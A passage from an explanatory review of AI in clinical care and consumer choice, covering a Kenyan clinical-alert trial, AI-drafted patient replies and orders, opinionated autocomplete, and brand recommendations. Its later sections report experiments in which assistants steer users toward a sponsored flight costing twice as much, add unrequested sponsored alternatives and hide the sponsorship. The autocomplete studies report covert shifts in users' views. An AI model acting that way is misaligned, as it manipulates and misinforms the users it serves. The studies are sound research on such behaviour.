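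An odds ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool, but the raw percentages show slightly more. Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be 1.08. The likeliest explanation is that the two groups of patients went to different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2 percent and 13 percent. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group was concentrated, that group will have more failures overall even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

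| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3 percent) | 16 of 400 (4 percent) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75 percent) | 10 of 1,000 (1 percent) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4 percent) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9 percent) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but total failures are higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic with more failures. The trial's statistical model accounts for such differences between clinics and between officers, so a few officers with many failures do not dominate the result.

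The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it doesn't show that the tool works, because its interval runs from 45 percent lower odds of failure to 8 percent higher. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted reduction in odds. Readers could wrongly take it to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had failures. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

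The result was imprecise mainly because the trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, which few changes to a record system would achieve. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate in the control group was 2 percent, as they had planned for. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, as his colleague Alastair Denniston points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

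Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Some officers in the control group had probably used the tool during the rollout, when about half of the clinicians had it, and may have kept what they learned. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, and in the rollout the pop-ups had little effect in the month before the coaching and repairs.

The physicians who reviewed the notes again preferred those of officers with the tool, and the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. The more specific measures did not improve. Among patients with a fever, correct use of antibiotics was no more common with the tool. Officers diagnosed malnutrition in 38 percent of the eligible young children with the tool and 36 percent without it, although Penda's published prompt requires the model to flag malnutrition that a clinician hasn't listed. These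 groups were small, with 250 children in the malnutrition comparison, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a better note always means better treatment.

### A review of 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4 percent of them and mostly so in 42.4 percent. It rated the advice neutral in 4.0 percent, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 3.1 percent and clearly so in 1.1 percent. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel judged their decision on whether to follow it justified in only 28.4 percent of cases.

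This is very different from the record of drug-interaction alerts, which clinicians override about 80 percent of the time, often correctly. Here the officers acted at least partly on most alerts, yet the panel judged most of their responses unjustified. Officers followed all or none of the advice in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been among the 573 cases in which they followed part of it.

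The officer was with the patient and may have known things that weren't in the written record the panel used, such as that a drug was out of stock or that the family could not afford a test. That could excuse some of the 716 decisions, but probably not most of them.

The high ratings for the advice also don't show whether it was worth a pop-up. A suggestion to record a child's arm measurement, which is used to detect malnutrition, can be safe and appropriate without being worth an interruption. To test the model's choice of colour, physicians would have to assign colours to the same cases themselves. They would need to include cases the model marked yellow or green, because a review of red alerts alone would miss problems that should have been red.

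### One model for the judgement and the interruption

The raters in the rollout study assessed the visits without seeing the model's colours, so their ratings allow a partial check of those colours. The table shows the share of visits in which the raters found an error, grouped by the model's final colour for that part of the record.

| Part of the record | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
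| History | 33 percent | 23 percent | 15 percent |
| Tests | 29 percent | 33 percent | 31 percent |
| Diagnosis | 46 percent | 35 percent | 21 percent |
| Treatment | 68 percent | 54 percent | 34 percent |

The colours are informative for history, diagnosis and treatment, where interrupting for red makes more sense than interrupting at random. They are useless for tests by this measure, since a clinician whose tests ended in red was no more likely to have made an error than one who got a tick.

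The tick is the riskiest of the three signals when the model is wrong. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green for treatment. Penda introduced the tick to show clinicians that no warning was coming, but Njeri described the tool's feedback to NPR as a "second thumbs-up or thumbs-down", like that of a superior. Clinicians who read the tick that way will be less likely to recheck their decisions. Once during the rollout, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the tool failed to suggest a safer one.

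Because the same model looks for dangers and chooses the alert colour, when it overlooks a danger it also returns the colour that lets the clinician carry on. If it exaggerates a danger, it can trigger a compulsory pop-up by mistake. A separate model for choosing the colour might sometimes catch the first one's error, although two models trained on similar data could easily make the same mistakes.

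An alert can also be correct but have the wrong colour. Njeri was treating a four-month-old boy for what looked like a cold when she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. She said she would otherwise have missed it. Yellow alerts are optional, so on a busier day she could have ignored this one. But a red alert for every feverish infant with a fast pulse would produce many false alarms, and Penda's clinicians already complained of alert fatigue.

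### Scoring clinicians on the model's colours

The model assesses the case and sets how forcefully the clinician is interrupted. For the left-in-red rate, it also determines whether the clinician has dealt with the problem. Managers use this rate to produce a ranking.

This is a reasonable way to check whether a tool is working. A high rate helped Penda discover that its software was slow, that alerts weren't visible, and that clinicians were writing their notes too late. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the rate includes alerts that clinicians deliberately reject. But when the rate is used to score individual clinicians, it counts a correct rejection as a failure. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything up. That clinician could give the right treatment and drop in the ranking, or switch to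 tablets that the patient couldn't keep down.

About 4 percent of the red alerts in the trial contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, and at least a third of visits in the rollout had an initial red response. If every clinician used the tool and each of those visits had one red alert, roughly 6,000 alerts a year would contain such advice. Clinicians need to feel free to reject them, and a ranking that penalises every rejection makes that harder.

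A clinician can also clear an alert without improving the patient's care. If the alert is for a missing breathing rate, the clinician can clear it by typing a plausible number instead of counting breaths. Penda could instead have physicians review a random sample of red alerts and score clinicians on whether their responses were justified. This would cost more, but clinicians would get credit for rejecting bad advice, and reviewers could find problems that only appear to have been fixed.

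The version in the trial also let officers copy parts of the model's suggestions into the notes. This saves typing and may be one reason the panel preferred their notes. It also means the quickest way to turn a red alert green may be to paste in the model's recommendation, which the same model then checks on the next call.

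## AI drafts that need only a signature: patient replies and medical orders

Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial could paste parts of AI Consult's suggestions into their notes. Other software writes the whole text before the clinician starts writing. For example, a language model can draft replies to questions that patients send through a hospital's online portal. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Since February 2026, two large makers of medical-record software have offered tools that draft prescriptions and test orders from the conversation during a visit.

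A draft works as a default. The clinician can accept it with one click, but to change it they have to read it, decide what is wrong and type something better. They can check a preset of 12 tablets at a glance, but a drafted reply contains many small decisions, such as how long to wait, which symptoms to watch for and whether to come in, and they have to check each one against the patient's message and record. The model also determines what the draft leaves out, and an omission is harder to notice than a wrong number because there is nothing on the screen to correct.

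### Inertia and automation bias

A clinician may leave a poor draft alone out of inertia, because changing it to what they would have written doesn't seem worth the effort. They may also leave it because of automation bias, which is over-reliance on a machine's output. In that case they trust the draft more than they should, so they check it less carefully or drop their own view in favour of the draft. Inertia corresponds to the effort explanation of defaults, while automation bias is closer to implied endorsement.

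Inertia and trust in the draft can both lead a doctor to send it unedited, but they call for different remedies. Making edits easier helps against inertia but does nothing for a doctor who hasn't noticed an error. To tell the two apart, researchers could later ask doctors, with the draft out of sight, what they would have advised. A doctor who kept the draft out of inertia would still give their own answer, while one who had come to trust it would be more likely to repeat the model's.

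*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered common questions about cataract surgery, some of them with drafts from GPT-4o. According to one draft, patients could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". The researchers call this automation bias, but it looks more like inertia, because the surgeon still knew what he would have advised. A colleague's comment about the drafts, "It changes our mindset", describes something closer to automation bias.

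### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch dangerous mistakes in drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area took part in a simulation, reviewing drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

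Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others changed something else in the draft and still sent the error. Edits are therefore a poor sign that someone has checked the medical content.

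In a survey afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool and 75 percent considered the drafts safe to use. Inertia probably doesn't explain the missed ketoacidosis, because few doctors who noticed that a child might be in danger would leave the reply unchanged. Biro's team suspects that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant, since people tend to check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. If so, better models will make fewer errors, but doctors will be more likely to miss each one.

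The study had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. The physicians also knew that no real child was at risk, so they may have taken less care than they would in their own clinics.

### Why doctors send drafts they would not have written

Research at Dartmouth, by contrast, suggests that doctors would have to rewrite AI drafts almost completely. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 patient messages along with clinicians' replies. They trained models on 144,000 of these and tested the drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. A separate model compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and estimated how much the clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply. No clinician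 edited the drafts, and the hospital does not use the models for live messages.

The best commercial model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that explained the elements of a good reply. Its drafts contained 43 percent of what the clinicians had written, but only 20 percent of the drafts' content had a match in the clinicians' replies. To turn a draft into their own reply, a clinician would have had to delete four fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two percentages into a single score and estimate that the best models would reduce editing by about a quarter. The score counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, which probably understates the saving, but it also ignores the time spent reading the draft.

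Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example of a draft that left out an important question. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

Most mismatches are probably less serious than that, because clinicians' replies differ from one another almost as much as the drafts differ from them. When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it estimated a saving of 24 percent, about the same as with the best models. A low score therefore means that a draft differs from one doctor's reply, which may not be the only good one.

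The Dartmouth and Biro results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Dartmouth team estimated how much a draft differs from what a doctor would write from scratch, while Biro's team observed what doctors changed in a draft they were given. If a draft acts as a default, doctors will make far fewer changes than that difference would suggest.

The Indian eye surgeons mostly accepted drafts that were much longer than the answers they wrote themselves. Their answers averaged 90 characters when written from scratch and 335 when they began as editable drafts, and the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 editable drafts. That may have been good for patients, because surgeons who rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them gave the ones that began as drafts higher marks for accuracy, completeness and safety.

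The surgeons also had a reason not to edit. They took 52 seconds on average to answer from scratch and 28 seconds with an editable draft. When they changed the draft, they took 50 seconds, so editing used up nearly all the time saved.

In real clinics, clinicians can ignore a draft and often do. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Clinicians who saw a draft chose to start from it 19.4 percent of the time, according to NYU Stern. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch. At that rate, clinicians save roughly 470 seconds for every 100 drafts they see, and the saving disappears if they spend six seconds looking at each of the 81 drafts they reject.

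Clinicians also seem to reject the worse drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a model check 1,570 drafts from Stanford's live system for errors. It flagged 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the others. The model was not very reliable, since its labels matched a physician's exactly for only half of 100 test messages. The drafts that clinicians used may also have answered easier questions. Still, choosing which drafts to use gives clinicians some protection that Biro's physicians, who had to review every draft, did not have.

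### What drafts change in a reply

In an experiment with cancer doctors, AI drafts changed both the medical content and the length of replies. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) asked six oncologists to each answer 26 invented patient messages without help, and then 26 new ones by editing drafts from GPT-4. Replies averaged 34 words without a draft and 160 with one, close to the drafts' average of 169.

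The researchers also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. They found no detectable difference between the edited replies and the drafts, but both differed clearly from what the oncologists had written alone. The doctors more often told patients to come in, or said what they themselves would do next, when they wrote without drafts, and gave more general education and self-care advice when they used them. In one of two analyses, doctors using drafts were also significantly less likely to recommend urgent evaluation, which is the most important part of a reply to someone with a dangerous symptom.

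Automation bias can't easily explain all of this, because the researchers did not tell the oncologists who had written the drafts. In 31 percent of cases, the oncologists believed a person had. They edited more when they thought the author was an AI system, but that could be because clumsy drafts needed more editing and also looked more artificial.

The oncologists noticed many of the worst drafts. They judged that 12 of the 156 could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited, and they made larger changes to drafts they considered more harmful. But the study was small, the messages were invented, and every doctor worked without drafts before working with them, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the differences.

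Drafts also made the doctors' replies more alike. When two oncologists answered the same message, their agreement on what to include was 0.10 without drafts and 0.52 with them, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could make care more consistent, which some of the Indian surgeons thought a hospital would want. But if the model leaves something out, many patients may not be told about it, whichever doctor they write to.

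Models tend to leave questions out of their replies. Seegmiller and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how often replies contained various elements. Their model figures are averages over three small models, so the large models that hospitals use may behave differently.

| Element of the reply | Clinicians | Models with a minimal prompt | Models with a prompt explaining the elements |
|---|---|---|---|
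| Question about symptoms | 36 percent | 2 percent | 26 percent |
| Question about medication | 30 percent | 5 percent | 13 percent |
| Medical assessment | 34 percent | 89 percent | 94 percent |
| Treatment or testing plan | 19 percent | 82 percent | 79 percent |

With a minimal prompt, the models usually went straight to an assessment and a plan, where a clinician would often have asked for more information. A doctor reviewing such a draft has to notice that a question is missing and add it, but the Indian surgeons were more inclined to cut. They made 39 deletions in the editable drafts and added new content to only 14 of them. Whoever writes the prompt can also change what the draft leaves out, since rewording it made questions about symptoms 13 times as common (last column).

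Doctors answering their own patients may keep more control over the content. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live study of 10,679 replies in primary care. Physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In the examples given, they kept the model's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that clinicians in live pilots adopted few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

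### Suggestions that shift the writer's own views

The surgeon said that drafts change doctors' mindset, but none of the studies of patient messages measured an effect on belief. Experiments on writing assistants for the general public did measure this effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side. Whenever the writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

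Independent judges then rated the opinion in each sentence. People were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good if their assistant was favourable, or bad if it was critical. These ratios come from a logistic regression, so they probably compare odds rather than percentages. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction.

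Convenience explains part of the effect on the writing. The assistant had the most influence on people who finished in less than 160 seconds. But it still had about half as much influence on those who took four to six minutes, ample time to write the required five sentences. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. Few noticed the slant. Even among those whose opinion the assistant opposed, only 30 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

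Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the shift.

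Views shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of assistant users who accepted none of its suggested words. They saved no typing, so inertia is an unlikely explanation for their shift. But because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may differ from the other participants, which makes this comparison weaker than the randomised one.

The other experiment tested whether warnings help. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift; "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The team preregistered both experiments, according to the abstract of an earlier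 version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, so it is less likely that they selected a striking result afterwards.

How far this applies to doctors is uncertain. The researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions, asked about public controversies and measured opinions only in the short term. A surgeon's view on when a patient can swim again rests on training and experience, and may be harder to change. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an "AI-generated, please review" notice above a draft will do much to protect the person who signs it from being swayed by it.

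### Orders drafted from a conversation

A drafted order can have more direct consequences than a drafted reply, because a pharmacy or laboratory acts on it. Oracle (2026) announced in February that its Clinical AI Agent, which already drafted visit notes for American doctors, could now draft orders too. It uses the audio of the visit to prepare orders for laboratory tests, imaging and other diagnostic studies, new and repeat prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. It fills in the details from previous order activity, the patient's order history, the physician's saved favourites and the organisation's preferences. The physician then reviews and approves the orders.

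Epic, the largest American vendor of medical records, released a similar tool called AI Charting in the same month. It drafts the note and queues orders based on the conversation. Epic says its built-in AI tools draw on information from across the medical record. Seven healthcare organisations were using AI Charting at its release, according to TechTarget. In August Oracle extended its own tool to billing codes.

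Clinicians may accept drafted orders more often than drafted replies, because accepting a complete order could save them more typing. A doctor can replace a drafted reply with two sentences of their own, but to replace a drafted prescription they have to enter the drug, dose, frequency and quantity.

The software also has to determine what counts as an order. Suppose a doctor says, "We could get a scan if the pain doesn't settle." If the software queues a scan, it turns an opt-in choice into an opt-out one, because the doctor has to delete an order they would otherwise have had to place. In the trial by Bongiovanni and colleagues, ticking the painkiller order in advance led to more orders, including some for patients who should have avoided the drug.

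That trial tested a fixed tick box, so its results can't be used to predict the effect of orders drafted from speech. Oracle's main published result, more than 200,000 hours of documentation time saved, doesn't show whether the tool changes what doctors order. Research on tools that work from the audio of a visit has also examined the notes. For example, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* studies the changes clinicians make to them. To measure the effect on ordering, a hospital could run the tool in shadow mode for a random half of its doctors and compare the orders the two halves sign.

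### A dose that nobody mentioned

Doctors often name a drug aloud without giving the dose, which the prescription must include. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "Let's start you on atorvastatin", a cholesterol drug that comes in tablets of 10 to 80 milligrams. The doctor's saved favourite is 40 milligrams, the hospital's usual starting dose is 20, and the patient stopped taking 10 some years ago because of muscle pain. Oracle's tool proposes dosages using sources of these kinds, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). Here the three sources lead to different doses, so a rule or a model has to determine which one appears.

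If the software takes the dose from the doctor's saved favourites, the doctor sees a complete order for 40 milligrams. The drug name came from the conversation and the dose from a list the doctor may have saved years earlier, but the two can look the same on the screen. At the end of a busy visit, a doctor could easily assume they had said 40. With an ordinary hospital preset, the doctor at least knows that someone else chose the number. Checking the order against a transcript wouldn't reveal a mistake, because nothing in the conversation contradicts 40. If the software left the dose blank, the doctor would have to actively choose one, which would take some typing.

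The doctor's signature can then make the software's guess look better than it was. Suppose that in 100 such visits, the doctor would have prescribed 40 milligrams to 60 patients and 20 milligrams to the rest without a draft. The software drafts an order for 40 milligrams every time, and the doctor corrects half of the drafts that differ from their own choice. Twenty patients get twice the dose that the doctor would have chosen. The record shows 80 prescriptions for 40 milligrams, and unless the software excludes orders that it drafted itself, it counts all 80 as evidence that the doctor prefers that dose. A hospital that judges the tool by how many drafts doctors sign unchanged would see a success rate of 80 percent, although the draft matched the doctor's own choice for only 60 patients.

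## Ranked product lists and sponsored options in AI assistants

Shops, travel sites and AI assistants usually offer several options, whereas a drafted prescription gives the doctor only one. People choose the options near the top of a list more often, partly because they never look at the rest.

### Being seen and being chosen

A simple model of a ranked list has two steps. Someone has to examine an option, and then has to choose it:

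chance of being chosen = chance of being examined at that rank × chance of being chosen once examined.

Suppose 90 percent of visitors to a travel site look at the first hotel listed and 20 percent look at the third, and 30 percent of those who look at a particular hotel book it, wherever it is listed. Then 27 percent of all visitors book that hotel when it is listed first (0.9 × 0.3), compared with 6 percent when it is listed third (0.2 × 0.3). The higher position alone gives it 4.5 times as many bookings.

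A hotel site's booking records reflect both a hotel's position in the list and its quality. Suppose 90 percent of visitors examine the top hotel and 30 percent of those book it, while only 20 percent examine the third hotel but 60 percent of those book it. Then 27 percent of all visitors book the top hotel and 12 percent book the third, even though the third is better. Software that ranks hotels by past bookings would keep them in that order, and the next month's bookings would seem to confirm the ranking. If the hotels swapped places, 54 percent of visitors would book the better one and 6 percent the other.

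Randomly ordering the list separates the effect of rank from people's preferences. If a booking site shuffles its hotels for some visitors, every hotel appears equally often at every rank. Comparing one hotel's bookings in first and third place then shows the effect of rank, and comparing two hotels in the same place shows which one people prefer. But bookings alone give only the ratios between ranks and between hotels. Suppose a hotel's booking rates at two ranks are 27 and 6 percent. Perhaps 45 and 10 percent of visitors examined it and 60 percent of those booked, but the rates would be the same if more visitors had examined it and a proportionally smaller share had booked. To find the actual rates, researchers also need to know what people looked at.

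The travel site Expedia showed some visitors their hotel results in random order and recorded which hotels they clicked on and booked. Raluca Ursu analysed these records in *The Power of Rankings* (2018). Hotels nearer the top got more clicks, but position did not affect which of the clicked hotels a visitor booked. This supports a simple model in which rank changes what people examine but not how much they like it.

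The booking result is less certain than the click result because Expedia randomised the order of the hotels but not which ones people clicked. Someone who clicks on a hotel far down the page has probably noticed an attractive price or photograph. The low-ranked hotels that get clicks may therefore be unusually appealing to those visitors, which could hide a disadvantage of low rank at the booking stage. The clicks also don't show why people start at the top. People may be saving effort, or they may treat a high rank as an implied endorsement because they assume the site lists its best hotels first.

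### Which options an assistant names

A visitor to a travel site can scroll to the fortieth hotel, but an AI assistant typically names a handful of options, and the user may never learn what else there was. The model of the ranked list therefore needs an additional first factor, the chance that an option appears at all, which shuffling the list doesn't change.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, studied this stage with six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked for recommendations of cordless drills, boat cruises, cat food, coffee makers and hiking jackets. Web search was off, and each request started a new session with no information about the user. They repeated the requests many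 times because a model can name different brands in response to the same question.

They measured the share of answers in which a brand appears and its mean reciprocal rank, which also reflects its position. A brand scores 1 when it comes first in an answer, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third and 0 when absent, and the scores are averaged over all the answers. Suppose brand A comes first in two of ten answers, third in three and is missing from five. It appears in 50 percent of answers and has a mean reciprocal rank of (2 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) ÷ 10 = 0.3. If brand B comes third in nine answers and is missing from one, it appears in 90 percent of answers but also scores 0.3.

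The equal scores depend on the assumption that third place is worth a third as much as first place. With the examination rates from the hotel example, third place is worth only 22 percent as much as first (0.2 ÷ 0.9), and users would examine brand A after 24 percent of requests and brand B after 18 percent. Which brand is better off depends on how people read an assistant's answers, which the study did not measure.

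When the request named only a product category, the models often left out established brands. Conventional popularity was a poor predictor of how prominently the models recommended a brand, while search interest and the amount of online conversation about it were better predictors. A plausible reason is that models learn brand names from text, which would favour brands people write about over brands they simply buy. The data can't confirm this explanation, and Malthouse and colleagues treat the association as exploratory.

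The choice of brands may also have weakened the measured link between popularity and recommendations. The team took the main competitors in each category from market data, so that it could notice when a model left one out, and then added brands that had turned up in preliminary trials with the models. Some of these were little-known brands that were in the data because models recommend them, which makes popularity look less important. This doesn't affect the finding that models left out established brands.

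Models could still retrieve many of the missing brands. Describing a user's needs changed which brands came up, so a user can get a more suitable list by saying what the product is for. Including a brand's distinctive selling points in the prompt could also bring back missing brands, but this is less useful because someone who has never heard of a brand doesn't know which words would retrieve it.

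An assistant that searches the web or a shop's catalogue takes its options from there and could give a different list. It may also partly copy the order in which the shop displays its products.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Companies can also pay to have an assistant favour them. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. An advert in a separate box doesn't change the assistant's answer, but a sponsor might prefer to appear in the answer itself.

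In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues from Princeton and the University of Washington tested what 23 models do when a company asks them to favour its sponsors. The models came from seven families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model played a booking assistant. Its system prompt, a company's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see, encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines' flights.

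The user asked for a flight on a given route and date, and the model had two to choose from. In the prompts, which Maier and colleagues reused, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, about twice as much as the $500 to $700 alternative, and was otherwise comparable. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results. Details such as occupation suggested that the user was either well off or poor. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

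Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70 percent, GPT-5.1 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent.

The models recommended the sponsored option to wealthier users 64 percent of the time and to poorer users 49 percent of the time. Only eight models recommended it to poorer users more than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74 percent of wealthier users. The paper gives two figures for how often Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to poorer users, 27 percent and 0 percent, but only 0 percent fits the model's overall average of 37 percent.

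The models were more willing to impose a loss on wealthier users, who would feel it less. Wu and colleagues represent the cost to the user as the price divided by the user's wealth, so an extra $750 is less than half a percent of the wealth of someone with $200,000 and half the wealth of someone with $1,500. Favoring poorer users in this way is kinder than the reverse, but recommending the more expensive flight to wealthy users still isn't good advice, because the flights were equivalent and the extra $750 bought them nothing.

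In a follow-up, the researchers gave the models the user's exact wealth and the company's commission, which was 1, 10 or 20 percent of the fare. Most models adjusted their recommendations to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one 21 percent of the time on average. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did so 82 percent of the time.

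Instructions to put the customer first made many models recommend the sponsored flight less often, though often still more than the instructions allowed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often under nearly every version of the instruction, and often more than 90 percent of the time even when told to serve only the customer.

### An unrequested alternative

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast every time. GPT-4o then checked the descriptions of both flights and found no false statements about fares, durations or stopovers.

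The models steered users by adding a sponsored flight and leaving out information. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted a price 21 percent of the time on average, mostly because of weaker models, and they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one, yet it left out the sponsorship in at least 95 percent of cases. Much like the doctors who saw Practice Fusion's paid alerts, a user reading this even-handed comparison would not have known why the second flight was there.

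Such figures depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They first measured a 3 percent rate of undisclosed sponsorship. The model that scored the answers had counted the word "sponsoring" in the assistants' private reasoning as disclosure to the user. After the researchers corrected this and two other faults, the rate was 72 percent for the open-weight models.

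The main result held up. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-3.5 did so 61 percent of the time and GPT-4o 45 percent.

Maier and colleagues consider their GPT-3.5 result of 61 percent close to the original, but that comparison is doubtful. They treat a figure of about 0.85 in the original regression table as log-odds, which would mean a rate of 70 percent. The figures in that table are probably ordinary rates, because it gives 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning, which never recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier users. Log-odds of zero would mean recommending it half of the time. If the figures are rates, the original result was about 85 percent, far above 61 percent.

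They also tested four requests that a user could add to get around the sponsorship. The most effective was to ask for a neutral comparison table first. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent with the open-weight models, and from 53 percent to zero with the two OpenAI models. Such a large effect from one sentence suggests that the models could easily identify which flight was better for the user. The request asked for both a table and neutrality, so the result doesn't show which of these reduced the sponsored recommendations. Testing a request for a table in a fixed format, without the word "neutral", would help to separate them.

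A comparison table covers only the options the assistant includes. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help from an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned one of the lenders or payday loans in all 200 trials. A table comparing three such lenders would omit the option of using none of them, which might be better for the user.

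### An agent that reads the shop page

People can also let an AI agent make the final choice. When asked to buy something, the agent reads the shop's page, compares the products and puts one in the basket. Software doesn't lose interest partway through a list, so one might expect a product's position not to affect the agent's choice.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents choose products in ACES, a simulated shop built for the study. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw a screenshot of eight products, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. It was told to examine all of them carefully and pick one that would suit a typical person. Everything it needed was on that one page, and the bottom row was visible without scrolling.

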